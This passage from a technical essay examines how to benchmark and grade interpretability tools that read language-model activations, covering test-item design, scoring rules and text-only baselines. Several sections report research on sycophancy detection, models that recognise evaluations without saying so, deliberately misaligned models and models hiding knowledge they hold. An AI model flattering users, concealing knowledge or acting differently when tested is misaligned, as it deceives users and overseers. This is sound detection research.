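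Giving an oracle more positions can make its answers about intermediate variables more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell where a value was. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions they gave the oracle, which they explain by suggesting that the relevant information may be spread over many activations. But an oracle that receives all the positions of "(3 + 4) × 2 =" has access to every digit in the question, so we can no longer tell from its answer whether any one activation held a 7. Extra positions therefore help someone investigating a long transcript, but they weaken the oracle's answer as evidence for step 3, that the subject model computed the value.

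### Question sets for the workspace

WorkspaceBench, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026, evaluates interpretability methods for the workspace, the small set of representations that a model can report and reason with. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) describes it as a benchmark for global workspace lenses and recommends its section on the desiderata of a workspace reader to anyone who wants to know which tasks a lens should do well on. mischief loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into output that is potentially workspace-like, somewhat interpretable and maybe causally relevant. This definition fairly describes the tools people call lenses, but no lens could fail it because each of the three properties is qualified, so a benchmark has to turn each property into a question with a right answer.

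A benchmark for the workspace is narrower than a benchmark for intermediate variables in general. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda takes the central scientific claim to be that a model stores some of its intermediate variables in a workspace. A workspace lens may therefore be working as intended when it misses a variable outside the workspace, such as the character count Claude uses to break lines.

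Gurnee and colleagues released their own question sets with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* reuses three of them, which differ a good deal in how well they fit the definition of an intermediate variable:

- The association set has 102 short passages about a concept that the passage never names. A passage about someone who can't go shopping without strangers taking photographs might evoke "fame". There is no question and no answer, so the concept is not a step on the way to anything.
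- The multi-hop set has 92 factual prompts whose answer depends on an unstated bridge entity. These fit the definition exactly, provided that the model actually goes through the bridge.
- The directed modulation set has the 21 topics described above. It tests whether a model can hold a topic in mind on request, an ability that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) counts among the special properties of the J-space. The topic is in the prompt, so a reader could get it from there.

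Only the 92 multi-hop prompts test for a value that the model needs but that isn't in the text. If a reader gets about half of them right, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### AObench

AObench, which Bauer and colleagues released in 2026, has eleven tasks for activation oracles. They describe it as a work in progress.

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
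|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for the same tokens taken from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details about the model's reasoning |
| Missing information | Notice that a question lacks a key fact, when the model has not noticed |
| Sycophancy | Detect that the model is flattering or deferring to the user |
| Taboo | Name a secret word that the model avoids |
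| PersonaQA | Answer questions about the instructions the model is following |
| MMLU prediction | Predict which answer the model would give to an exam question if interrupted mid-reasoning |
| Number prediction | Name the numbers in an equation from its activations |
| Vagueness | Describe the model's reasoning concretely enough to be wrong |
| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the text, for example not mistaking ice cubes for hen houses |
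| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

The tasks cover most of the properties in the first table. The hallucination, vagueness and domain confusion tasks test whether an oracle's answers are specific and not fabricated. The activation sensitivity task, which Bauer and colleagues consider one of their most promising, tests whether a readout is true of the run. The tokens are the same both times, so an oracle that only identifies them would give the same answer.

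None of the eleven cleanly tests for intermediate variables, however. The secret word in Taboo comes from the model's training. The target in MMLU prediction is an answer, although the model has not yet given it. Number prediction seems closest, but an oracle could do well by recovering the digits of the equation, which are in the text. AObench is therefore better evidence about whether an oracle is generally trustworthy than about whether it can find an intermediate variable such as the 7.

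### Solvability and targetedness

Bauer and colleagues developed two principles, solvability and targetedness, for writing the questions in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought written by the subject model into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle then had to answer the question from the activations of the first part.

A question is solvable if the activations plausibly contain the answer. They think many questions in the older LatentQA data probably failed this condition. If the answer isn't there, the oracle can reduce its training error only by guessing, so unsolvable questions may teach it to hallucinate. For targetedness, which they do not formally define, their instructions required questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. They also criticise the older questions for asking about details of the user's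 prompt rather than the model's internal reasoning. They recommend that test questions also be solvable and targeted.

Solvability is hard to verify because confirming that an activation contains an answer requires a reader we already trust. Even AObench may include unsolvable questions. If a model has not detected that a question is missing information, its activations may contain nothing about the gap. An oracle that fails the missing-information task could be weak, or its output could be correct because the activations contained nothing to find.

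Targetedness is a particular problem for intermediate variables. The text "(3 + 4) × 2 =" determines the 7, so only a reader of limited ability would find a question about that value hard to answer from the text. The training questions of Bauer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking what the subject model went on to write, which the earlier text does not settle. Questions about a correct sum cannot avoid it in this way, so a test designer can only choose items on which a reader's answers are likely to reveal that it relies on the text or on general knowledge.

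### Choosing an item

An item must meet four conditions to be usable. First, the subject model must answer it correctly without writing any steps. Many current models write out their reasoning by default, so the researcher has to turn this off and accept only an immediate answer. A single correct answer may be luck. A model that guesses among ten plausible capitals is right 10% of the time, but it gets two matched questions right only 1% of the time, so it is safer to keep an item only when the model also answers the matched questions correctly.

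Second, the value must be absent from the text, including the answer, any worked examples earlier in the prompt, and the instructions to the reader. Numbers need particular care. In (2 + 5) × 10 = 70, the sum 7 seems to be absent, but many models write numbers one digit at a time, so the first token of their answer is "7". A lens that returns "7" at the equals sign may only be showing what the model is about to output.

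Third, the model must use the variable to reach the answer, which is the hardest condition to meet. Fourth, each item should have a partner with the same or nearly the same words but a different value of the variable. Partners expose readers that respond to the words alone, as AObench's activation sensitivity task does.

The researcher should also decide which layers to read before looking at any results, because a model with 80 layers gives 80 chances at every position to find the expected word. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets a range of layers in advance for each model, excluding the early and final layers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the range is layers 34 to 75. The researchers chose it using properties of the J-lens and separate text, so they could not adjust it to suit their results. But a range defined by where the J-lens gives coherent and persistent readouts may favour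 readers that work in a similar way.

### Ways around the variable

The most familiar shortcut is a stored link such as the one between Dallas and Austin. Researchers can filter out pairs that may have occurred together in training, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did. They can also give the model a prompt that mentions Dallas and asks for a capital without mentioning a state. If the model still answers "Austin", the item provides little evidence that it identifies the state first.

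The answers to some questions do not depend on the intermediate variable, so a model can answer them without computing it. For example, a model can answer "Is (3 + 4) × 2 even?" without adding 3 and 4, because any whole number multiplied by 2 is even. Such questions are easy to find by changing the variable's value and checking whether the correct answer changes.

An equivalent calculation is harder to rule out. As we saw, the model can get 14 from 6 + 8 without adding 3 and 4. No choice of digits prevents this, but a careful choice can at least give the two calculations different intermediate values.

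A model may also use more than one route at the same time. In a *J-Space* experiment on a model processing Spanish, one route seemed to use the fact that the text was in Spanish for automatic language processing, while another made that fact available for report and reasoning. An intervention disrupted only the second route. A reader could therefore be right that "Spanish" is in the workspace while the model continues the text by other means.

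A model may not use a component designed to hold its intermediate results. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a small model of 5.9 million parameters in which four modules compete to write to a shared workspace, which then sends its contents to all four. Two trained copies answered all 8,192 held-out questions correctly, but tests showed that they made almost no use of what the workspace sent out. The design and the perfect score were therefore not enough to establish that the model relied on the workspace. This model is tiny and differs in structure from an ordinary transformer, so the result shows only that this can happen.

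### A good item and a bad one

"(3 + 4) × 2 =" and "(3 + 2) × 4 =" make a good pair of test questions because they contain the same tokens in a different order. A reader that detects only which digits are present cannot tell them apart. The first has a sum of 7 and an answer of 14, and the second has 5 and 20, so neither sum appears in its question or answer. If the model multiplies first, it gets 6 and 8 for the first question and 12 and 8 for the second, so reading 7 from the first or 5 from the second would suggest that it added first.

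The third arrangement, "(4 + 2) × 3 =", is a less useful test because 4 + 2 and 2 × 3 both equal 6, so a readout of 6 could come from either calculation.

The pair still does not force the model to add first. The question "The chemical element with atomic number 3 + 4 is" does so more reliably, because there is no obvious way to get the answer, nitrogen, by looking up elements 3 and 4 (lithium and beryllium) separately and combining them. But this question has no partner with the same words and a different answer, because 4 + 3 is also 7. In practice, a test set needs both types. With either type, a reader could still recover the digits in the right order and add them itself, so the reader needs a separate check.

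"The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" illustrates a hidden step well, but it is a bad test item because the model can go straight from Dallas to Austin. If it does, the reader can still return "Texas" because Texas is so closely associated with Dallas. The result would then be counted as a success even though the model never took the hidden step.

A partner question helps with the second of these problems. "The capital of the country that contains Dallas is" differs by a single word and has the United States as its intermediate value. A reader that returns "Texas" for both questions is probably responding to "Dallas". It is not necessarily wrong, since the model may retrieve the state as a related fact even when the question is about the country. The pair can show whether "United States" becomes more prominent when the question requires it. The direct link between Dallas and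 Austin remains, and the best way to address it is to replace Dallas with a small town that few texts mention together with the state capital.

### What happens when researchers keep only solved questions

The first condition, that the model answers correctly, is standard practice. Tests of the R-lens, for example, kept only the two-hop and foreign-language questions that each subject model could answer. This is sensible because a model that fails the question may never have computed the intermediate value. But it also assumes that a model that answers correctly did compute the value, which is part of what the reader was supposed to help establish.

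Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 100 two-hop questions. It computes the bridge entity in 50 of them, and gets 40 of those right and 10 wrong. It answers another 20 correctly through direct links and gets the remaining 30 wrong. The filter keeps the 60 questions answered correctly, including the 20 in which the model never computed the bridge entity. A perfect reader would return the bridge entity for 40 of the 60 and nothing for the other 20, and so would score 67%, while a reader that recovers the text and works out the bridge entity itself would score 100%.

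The same filter discards the 10 questions where the model found the bridge but failed at the second step. On these questions, a perfect reader would have shown exactly where the model went wrong, which is one of the main reasons to want a reader.

When a model answers wrongly, the value in its activations is also most likely to differ from the one implied by the text. If a model answers 16 to (3 + 4) × 2, it may have got 8 for the sum. A reader that returns "8" has then found a value that correct arithmetic on the text would not produce. The multiplication experiment on Qwen2.5-7B was informative because its descriptions usually matched Qwen's wrong digits rather than the right ones. But the model might have added correctly and then doubled 7 wrongly, so a readout of "7" could also be right. Because the correct readout is uncertain for such items, it makes sense to keep them as a separate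 set and check whether readouts change with the model's errors, without marking each readout as right or wrong.

The filter also favours easy and familiar questions, which are the most likely to have appeared in some form in the model's training data and so the most open to shortcuts. Because each model solves different questions, each is tested on a different set. The R-lens's lead over the J-lens grew with model size, but the filter presumably also kept more of the difficult questions for larger models, which could explain part of the increase.

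A more basic omission is that every item starts from a value that somebody expected. In their replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and his collaborators found tokens, such as the Chinese characters for "what does this mean", that seemed to become active on ambiguous sentences and affect how the model processed them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* presents this as preliminary evidence. No one would have written a test item for it, so finding it would not raise a reader's score on a benchmark of expected values.

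One way to avoid the circularity is to train a model to compute its answers in a known way. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers to follow a known circuit, so that parts outside the circuit could not affect the output. Because training fixes the route to the answer, researchers don't have to infer it from correct answers or discard the questions that the model fails. *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look for causal pathways and variables, uses existing language models instead. Small models built for the purpose are less realistic, so a reader that finds every variable in one may still fail on a large model that has learned its own methods, with several routes to the same answer.

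## Grading a readout

Given the activations for (3 + 4) × 2, a reader might return "7", "seven", "an odd number", "8" or nothing. Graders must decide how to score each of these results, and their choices can change which of two readers ranks higher.

### Labels

A probe returns one label per activation, and its usual score is accuracy, the share of items with the correct label. Accuracy counts all errors alike, so 8 costs as much as 15 when the sum is 7. It also depends on how easy the values are to guess. Researchers often adjust for this with

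adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. Always answering "10" is right for 11% of sums of two digits, so an accuracy of 56% becomes an adjusted score of about 0.5.

For yes/no questions, accuracy also depends on how readily the reader answers "yes". Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle whether a model was being sycophantic. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No". But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, giving an AUC (or AUROC) of 0.83. AUC measures how well the scores separate "yes" items from "no" items. Bauer and colleagues recommend it for such questions, partly because it changes less with the wording. However, AUC can overstate how ready a reader is for use. An oracle that always answers "No" will never flag a case until someone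 uses labelled examples to choose a better threshold.

### Word lists

The usual score for a lens is top-k recall, the share of items for which the expected word is among the first k words. If k is 10, a word ranked tenth counts as much as a word ranked first. Mean reciprocal rank distinguishes them by averaging 1/rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.53.

Either score needs a rule for what counts as the expected word. A strict rule that accepts only "Texas" rejects "Texan" and the Chinese name for the state, although both may show that the lens found the right concept. A loose rule that accepts the first fragment of a word would count "phot" as correct for "photosynthesis", but "phot" also begins "photograph". Similarly, the early two-hop test on LLaMA-2 scored only the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which may also fit Stevie Nicks.

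The choice of words to look for can matter as much as the choice of lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a study of models that recognise a test without saying so, used a J-lens at the start of the model's reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. One way of scoring the word list, which the study labels as Anthropic's, gave a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, while a score based on an extended vocabulary gave 0.717. On WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots, the figures were 0.676 and 0.821. Both methods used the same lens, so a low score may only mean that the researcher looked for the wrong words.

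Some tokens also rank highly for reasons unrelated to the input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens favours certain tokens and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If the expected value is a favoured token, the lens will score a hit regardless of what the activation holds. Filtering out junk tokens, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey do for the J++ lens, removes some of these hits but also raises the rank of every word below the removed tokens. If the expected word is at rank 12 with five junk tokens above it, removing them moves it to rank 7, and top-ten recall improves even though the lens has extracted nothing more from the activation.

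Scores also differ in how they combine layers. Gurnee and colleagues accepted a hit at any layer, while the tests of the R-lens averaged over layers. A value that appears at 3 of 60 layers gets full credit under the "any layer" rule and 0.05 under the average. The "any layer" rule suits values that a model holds at only a few layers, but it gives a lens many chances to be right by luck. The average favours values that stay in the list across many layers, such as a word that the lens associates with the prompt from the first layer to the last.

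A benchmark of lenses, such as WorkspaceBench, may also have to compare different kinds of output. According to mischief, a lens usually returns a distribution over tokens but sometimes returns multi-token output. Top-k recall can grade a distribution, but longer output needs its own matching rule or a judge.

### Sentences and the models that judge them

When a question has a one-word answer, such as the secret word in the Taboo task, a program can check for an exact match. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it rejects "the sum is seven" if the expected answer is "7". If the program instead searches for "7" anywhere in the response, it also accepts "7 or 8".

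For open-ended answers, researchers usually have another language model grade the readout using some reference information. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it may also give a vague answer too much credit. If a description mentions "the state where the city is" and the reference information identifies the city as Dallas, the judge may supply "Texas" itself and mark the description correct.

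A judge's errors also make good and bad readers look more alike. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of all others. A reader that is right on 40 of 100 items then scores 36 + 12 = 48, and one that is right on 30 scores 27 + 14 = 41, so a gap of ten points shrinks to seven. In general,

measured score = s p + f (1 − p)

where p is the true share of right answers, s is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of other answers it accepts. A researcher who estimates s and f from answers graded by hand can solve for p. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both readers, which is doubtful if one of them is much vaguer.

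Bauer and colleagues found that judges can be unreliable. They tried to train oracles using a judge's grades as the reward. The judge followed a rubric that included whether the answer was specific and falsifiable, whether it added any insight, and whether it changed when the activations came from a different context. The oracles improved on some tests and got worse on others. In related experiments, the researchers struggled to get a judge to label good and bad answers correctly, even with an explicit rubric. They recommend reading a sample of every new oracle's answers by hand.

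### Wrong, vague and withheld answers

We define these terms by the values a readout leaves possible. A right answer leaves only the correct value. A wrong answer rules out the correct value, so "an even number" is wrong when the sum is 7, even though it doesn't specify a sum. A vague answer leaves the correct value and at least one other. A withheld answer makes no claim, either because the reader outputs "cannot tell" or because its confidence is below a set threshold.

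A lenient judge may accept "the result of an addition" because it is true, although a withheld answer would be just as informative.

Suppose reader A answers 40 of 100 items correctly, 30 incorrectly and 20 vaguely, and withholds an answer on 10. Reader B is more cautious, with 30 correct, 5 incorrect, 15 vague and 50 withheld.

| Scoring rule | Reader A | Reader B | Better reader |
|---|---|---|---|
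| Right answers, as a share of all items | 40% | 30% | A |
| Right or vague answers, as a share of all items | 60% | 45% | A |
| Right answers, as a share of right and wrong answers | 57% | 86% | B |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 10 | 25 | B |
| Items without a wrong answer | 70% | 95% | B |

Every rule in the table has a weakness that could inflate a reader's score. Counting only right answers rewards guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty. Accepting vague answers rewards a reader that returns "a number" every time. The share of right answers among right and wrong ones is 100% for a reader that answers one easy item correctly and withholds the rest. The last rule gives 100% to a reader that withholds every answer.

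A penalty for wrong answers makes the trade-off explicit. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, A scores 40 − 30λ and B scores 30 − 5λ. B scores higher when λ is above 0.4, meaning that a wrong answer does more than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A reader with probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1. The penalty should be higher for someone who will act on a single readout than for someone collecting hypotheses to test.

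A vague answer can still deserve some credit. If there are K equally likely values and the readout leaves m of them, including the correct one, a natural measure is

credit = log(K/m) / log K

With 17 possible sums, "7" scores 1, "an odd number" scores 0.27 and "the result of an addition" scores 0. This scoring method requires a list of possible values, which exists for sums but not for most open-ended descriptions. A cruder alternative is to ask the judge whether a description mentions the answer and whether it singles the answer out. In the test of autoencoders on competition mathematics, accepting any mention of the answer would have doubled the score for the problems Gemma solved.

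### What oracles score on AObench

AObench combines eleven tasks into one chance-adjusted score. For oracles that read Qwen3-8B, the original training recipe scored 0.244 and Bauer and colleagues' improved recipe scored 0.435. Replacing ordinary web text with text the subject model had written raised the original recipe's score only to 0.274. If a score of 1 means perfect performance, as it usually does after this adjustment, the best oracle was less than halfway from guessing to perfect.

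The specificity score, also adjusted for chance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. This is a large relative improvement, but the score is still far below the maximum, and judges are least reliable on this kind of question.

The hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, apart from the early setback described above. The score is a normalised average of four tasks: avoiding obvious errors, identifying the subject of the text, noticing missing information and naming the numbers in an equation. It is not the share of an oracle's statements that are true, so an oracle could raise it by getting better at recognising subjects while inventing just as many intermediate values.

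On the backtracking task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. AObench therefore gives oracles activations from at least 20 tokens by default, so its scores are weak evidence of what an oracle could find in one activation.

Bauer and colleagues warn that several of their measures change with the wording of the prompt. The ranking of the training recipes stayed the same across repeated runs and small changes to the method, so the comparison between recipes is more reliable than the scores themselves.

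### The search problem

A lens gives a separate word list for every layer and position, and the expected value may turn up in one of them by chance. Suppose a researcher looks for any of 20 words related to Texas among the top 50 of a vocabulary of 100,000. If the ranking were random, the probability of a hit in one list would be about 20 × 50 / 100,000, or 1%. Over 30 layers and 10 positions, there are 300 lists. If they are independent, the probability of at least one hit is

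1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A lens that reads nothing would therefore "find" Texas in about 95 of 100 prompts.

Real lists are not independent, because each layer only adds an update to the vector from the layer below. If the 300 lists behaved like 30 independent ones, the probability of at least one misleading hit would be 26%, which is still far too high. Real rankings are also not random. A lens applied near the token "Dallas" is much more likely to return "Texas" than an arbitrary word, so the chance of a misleading hit may be well above 1% per list.

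Researchers' tools make this kind of search easy. Gurnee and colleagues' viewer for the J-lens shows the top word at each layer and position, and lets the user select words and see their ranks across the whole grid. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the selected words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The viewer works well for exploring, but a word that someone selects after seeing the grid has had hundreds of chances to appear.

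Neuroscientists met a similar problem after the dead salmon study. Méloux and colleagues recall that some studies found spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour because their analyses were not independent. The equivalent mistake in a study of activations is to use the same items to choose the best layer and to report its accuracy.

Fixing the layer and position in advance avoids the search but may miss a value that appears elsewhere. A researcher who doesn't know where to look can choose the layer and position on one set of items and report the score on another, or search everywhere and run the same search for a control value. For the pair (3 + 4) × 2 and (3 + 2) × 4, the second method means searching the activations of each question for both 7 and 5. If the search finds the correct sum in 70% of questions and the other sum in 50%, only the 20-point difference is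 evidence that the lens distinguishes them.

A stricter threshold also works. To keep the probability of any chance hit across 300 lists to at most 5%, the probability of a chance hit in each list can be at most 1 in 6,000. This holds even if the lists are not independent, but it requires a good estimate of the chance rate in a single list.

With a verbalizer, the search can also cover the wording of the question. The study of unspoken evaluation awareness reports its activation oracle's results for one question and one layer, chosen because they gave the highest median AUC across the four benchmarks. The question offered two answers, with deployment named first, and the layer was at 75% of the model's depth. Unless they were chosen using separate items, the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. The effect may be small. With a standard error of 0.02, similar to some of that study's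 lens results, the best of 20 independent but useless readouts would average an AUC of about 0.54. Selection on this scale could make a useless readout look slightly informative, but it could not explain the J-lens's AUC of 0.821 on WildChat.

AObench raises a smaller concern of the same kind, because Bauer and colleagues used it both to compare layers and to report the final recipe's results. But moving to the better single layer accounted for only 0.025 of the total improvement of 0.191.

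### Where the correct value comes from

All these scores compare a readout with a value labeled correct. For most test items, that value comes from the logic of the task. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, and Dallas is in Texas. Such labels are clear and easy to produce, but they may not match what the model did. If the model went through 6 and 8 instead of 7, a reader that accurately returns "6" gets no credit.

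A method's training can rely on the same assumption. *MIB* includes a test of how well methods locate causal variables inside a model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels to break activations into simpler parts, did no better than individual neurons. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to find a specified variable, but someone has to propose the right one.

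A second source is what the model goes on to write, which Bauer and colleagues used for their training questions. This avoids assuming a particular method of solving the problem, but a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same activations can lead to different text. If the model would write "7" in 80% of continuations and "8" in the rest, even a perfect reader of the activations could match the text only 80% of the time. Sampling several continuations and keeping only the questions on which they agree would reduce this problem.

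Written reasoning is a weaker guide to steps that the model normally leaves out. If we ask a model how it got 14, it will probably describe adding 3 and 4 first, because that is the standard method. Writing out the steps is also a different computation from answering immediately, so an explanation that accurately describes the written steps may not describe how the model gets the answer without them.

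Researchers can also compare a readout with the result of another interpretability method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies this way and by varying the prompts. Agreement is strong evidence if the methods tend to fail in different ways, but much weaker if both can make the same mistake, as when a lens and a verbalizer both return "Texas" because of its association with Dallas. Bauer and colleagues suggest building future training questions from topics that recur in many autoencoder descriptions of the same activation. This would filter out errors that vary between descriptions, but the oracle would still be trained to repeat any error the autoencoder makes consistently.

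Researchers can grade a readout more reliably when they put the fact into the model themselves. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues used small transformers that follow a known circuit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a larger model that had been deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to an autoencoder did better than those without, and could succeed even without the model's training data. However, this test grades the investigation as a whole, so an agent can reach the right verdict after reading several false descriptions, as long as it recognises or ignores them.

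## Baselines: could the answer come from somewhere else?

Step 2 of the argument requires a readout to be correct because of the activation. Suppose an activation oracle receives an activation from "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", is asked "Which US state is the model thinking of?", and answers "Texas". The question alone narrows the answer to 50 states, and Texas is one of the more likely guesses. The oracle could also use its own knowledge of geography, or recover the word "Dallas" from the activation.

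A baseline measures how well a reader could do from a source like these.

| Possible source of the answer | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The wording of the question | The same reader and question, with no activation |
| The reader's own knowledge | The same reader, with no activation or with one from another prompt |
| Values that are common in the test | Always giving the most common answer |
| Input text recovered from the activation | A language model that gets the text and no activation |

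Running a reader without an activation measures the effects of wording and knowledge together. But the reader always had activations during training, so it may behave oddly without one. Swapping in an activation from another prompt avoids this problem. The other prompt should have a different answer, so that the researcher can also count how often the readout changes to match that answer.

### Text inversion

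Text inversion means recovering the text around an activation and answering from that text. As we saw, such a readout passes step 2 but not step 3, and we could have learned as much by reading the prompt.

Any method that reads activations can have this problem, but the training of activation oracles encourages it. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that about 600,000 of the original oracles' million training examples ask for words just before or after an activation. Bauer and colleagues point out that in ordinary web text the earlier words often suffice to predict the later ones, so recovering text can help with both tasks. An oracle that recovers a question can then answer it with abilities it already had as a language model.

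This training can be hard to override. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some readers to reproduce the text before an activation, then trained them to answer questions. On one test, the readers that had seen two or three million examples of the first task tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

Autoencoders aren't trained on this task, but their descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a description of under 500 tokens cannot copy a whole training text, because those texts are longer. The limit doesn't prevent a description from copying "(3 + 4) × 2 =", which is far shorter than 500 tokens.

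### Working out what the activation contributes

In this example with invented numbers, we ask an oracle to name the state for each of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

| What the reader gets | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers "Texas") | 12 |
| The question, with no activation | 15 |
| The question and an activation from another prompt | 5 |
| The question and the right activation | 60 |
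| The text of the prompt, read by an ordinary language model | 90 |

The oracle gets 60 right with the activation and 15 without it, so the activation accounts for 45 points. That is 53% of the 85 points the oracle could have gained. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck.

With an activation from another prompt, the score falls to 5, lower than with no activation. This drop is a good sign if the oracle's answers now match the other prompt's state. A match in 57 of the 100 cases would clearly show that the readout depends on the activation.

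The text-only score of 90 is harder to interpret. It shows that an oracle could get all 60 of its correct answers by recovering the city's name and looking up the state, but not that the oracle did so. The language model in the last row is a very strong baseline because it solves the problem itself. Given "(3 + 4) × 2 =", it would return 7 every time, so even a method that read the 7 perfectly from the subject model could only match its score.

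The baseline is even stronger if the text-only model is a copy of the subject model, because it can then compute the same activations as it reads. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same objective as their oracle, but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they are not confident enough in this result to present it as strong evidence. They say that if the result held on every task, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, but would be no better than text-only models for monitoring.

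A fairer test of text inversion recovers the text from the activation and gives a language model only that text. If the model got 58 right in our example, text inversion could explain nearly all of the oracle's 60 correct answers. This would not prove that the oracle works this way, but we would have little reason to believe it does anything more.

A baseline can also vary a lot between values, which an average score hides. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* used models that had each learned a secret word, and measured how often descriptions of one model mentioned another model's word. Most words rarely appeared in this way, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where the secret was a different word. A mention of "book" is therefore weak evidence that "book" is the secret, and the paper attributes its high score for that word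 to these frequent mentions.

### How oracles did when the text could not help

Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on safety-related tasks. They designed three of these tasks so that recovering nearby text would not help, and the oracles did badly on all three.

In the first experiment, the subject model had to answer arithmetic problems immediately. The oracle received activations either from the whole prompt or only from the tokens that open the model's reply, and was asked to predict the number the model was about to give. It mostly answered "10" to one wording of the question and "12" to another, whether the right answer was −8369 or 138. The researchers did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, so the oracle might still have held some information about the answer, as a yes/no oracle biased toward "No" can.

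The second task was to detect sycophancy. The researchers found about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer. The model's written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The test set had 10 prompts with hints and 10 without. The oracle, given activations from the model's whole reply, distinguished prompts with hints from those without with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

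Bauer and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to the oracles' tendency to answer "No". This explanation works only if the AUC of 0.60 was computed from the oracle's yes/no answers, because the tendency would not affect an AUC computed from its underlying scores. The small test set may matter as much, because with one reply for each of 20 prompts, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13.

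The third task used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a key fact, such as a swimming pool problem that gave either the length and width or only the area. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same words into its reasoning about the incomplete problem. The oracle classified information as missing in 59% of cases when the problem was complete and 57% when it was incomplete. It classified both versions the same way for 53 of the 54 phrases. When the model reasoned about the incomplete problem in its own words, the oracle classified information as missing in 78% of cases, so it may have been detecting signs of confusion in the wording.

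### Why is the model about to change its mind?

The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack, or revise its reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 moments where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text. In one, the model had concluded that the answer was −4006 and was about to write "Wait, but let me verify the last step again". About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text alone, about 100 remained, or roughly 4% of the 2,300.

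They also compared the oracle with language models that got the same tokens as text.

| Task | Oracle | Language model given the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why the model is about to backtrack | About 10% correct and specific | 0 of 181 correct |
| Choose the reason from four options | 66% | 47% |
| Predict the next tokens in the reasoning (F1) | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Predict the previous tokens (F1) | 0.45 | 0.20 |

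F1 combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that were predicted. The F1 gap is largest for previous tokens, as we would expect of an oracle trained to recover text. The multiple-choice test had only 15 questions, so the difference between 66% and 47% is about three questions.

A language model that gets only the tokens whose activations the oracle reads is often too weak a baseline, because those activations also carry information about earlier text. If the tokens are only ". Wait,", the language model has almost no information, while the oracle may be able to recover several earlier words. Adding the user's prompt to the tokens raised the language model's number of correct explanations from 0 to 51.

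One experiment edited the reasoning that led up to the backtracking in 15 cases, but kept the tokens whose activations the oracle read the same. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed correctly from algebraic identities to digits. It changed correctly in 8 of the 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading. The explanation stayed the same in 5 cases and changed to a wrong one in 2.

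The eight correct changes are evidence that the oracle used the activations, since the tokens had not changed. But the oracle may have recovered only the earlier words from the activations. AObench's activation sensitivity task has the same weakness. Different answers for the same tokens show that the oracle is sensitive to context, but it could get that context by text inversion.

One positive result is harder to explain by text inversion. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" vector to the model's activations, too little to noticeably change its output. The oracle described the model as thinking about the sea and feeling adventurous, while a language model that read the output detected nothing. The oracle was therefore detecting something absent from the text. However, a vector added along one direction may be much easier to detect than a value the model computes itself.

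### When the reader already knows the secret

Some Chinese models have learned facts about politically sensitive subjects but deny them or refuse to discuss them. Jakkli and colleagues hoped an oracle could extract these facts from Qwen3's activations. They gave Qwen3 prompts about Tiananmen Square, the persecution of Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding anything.

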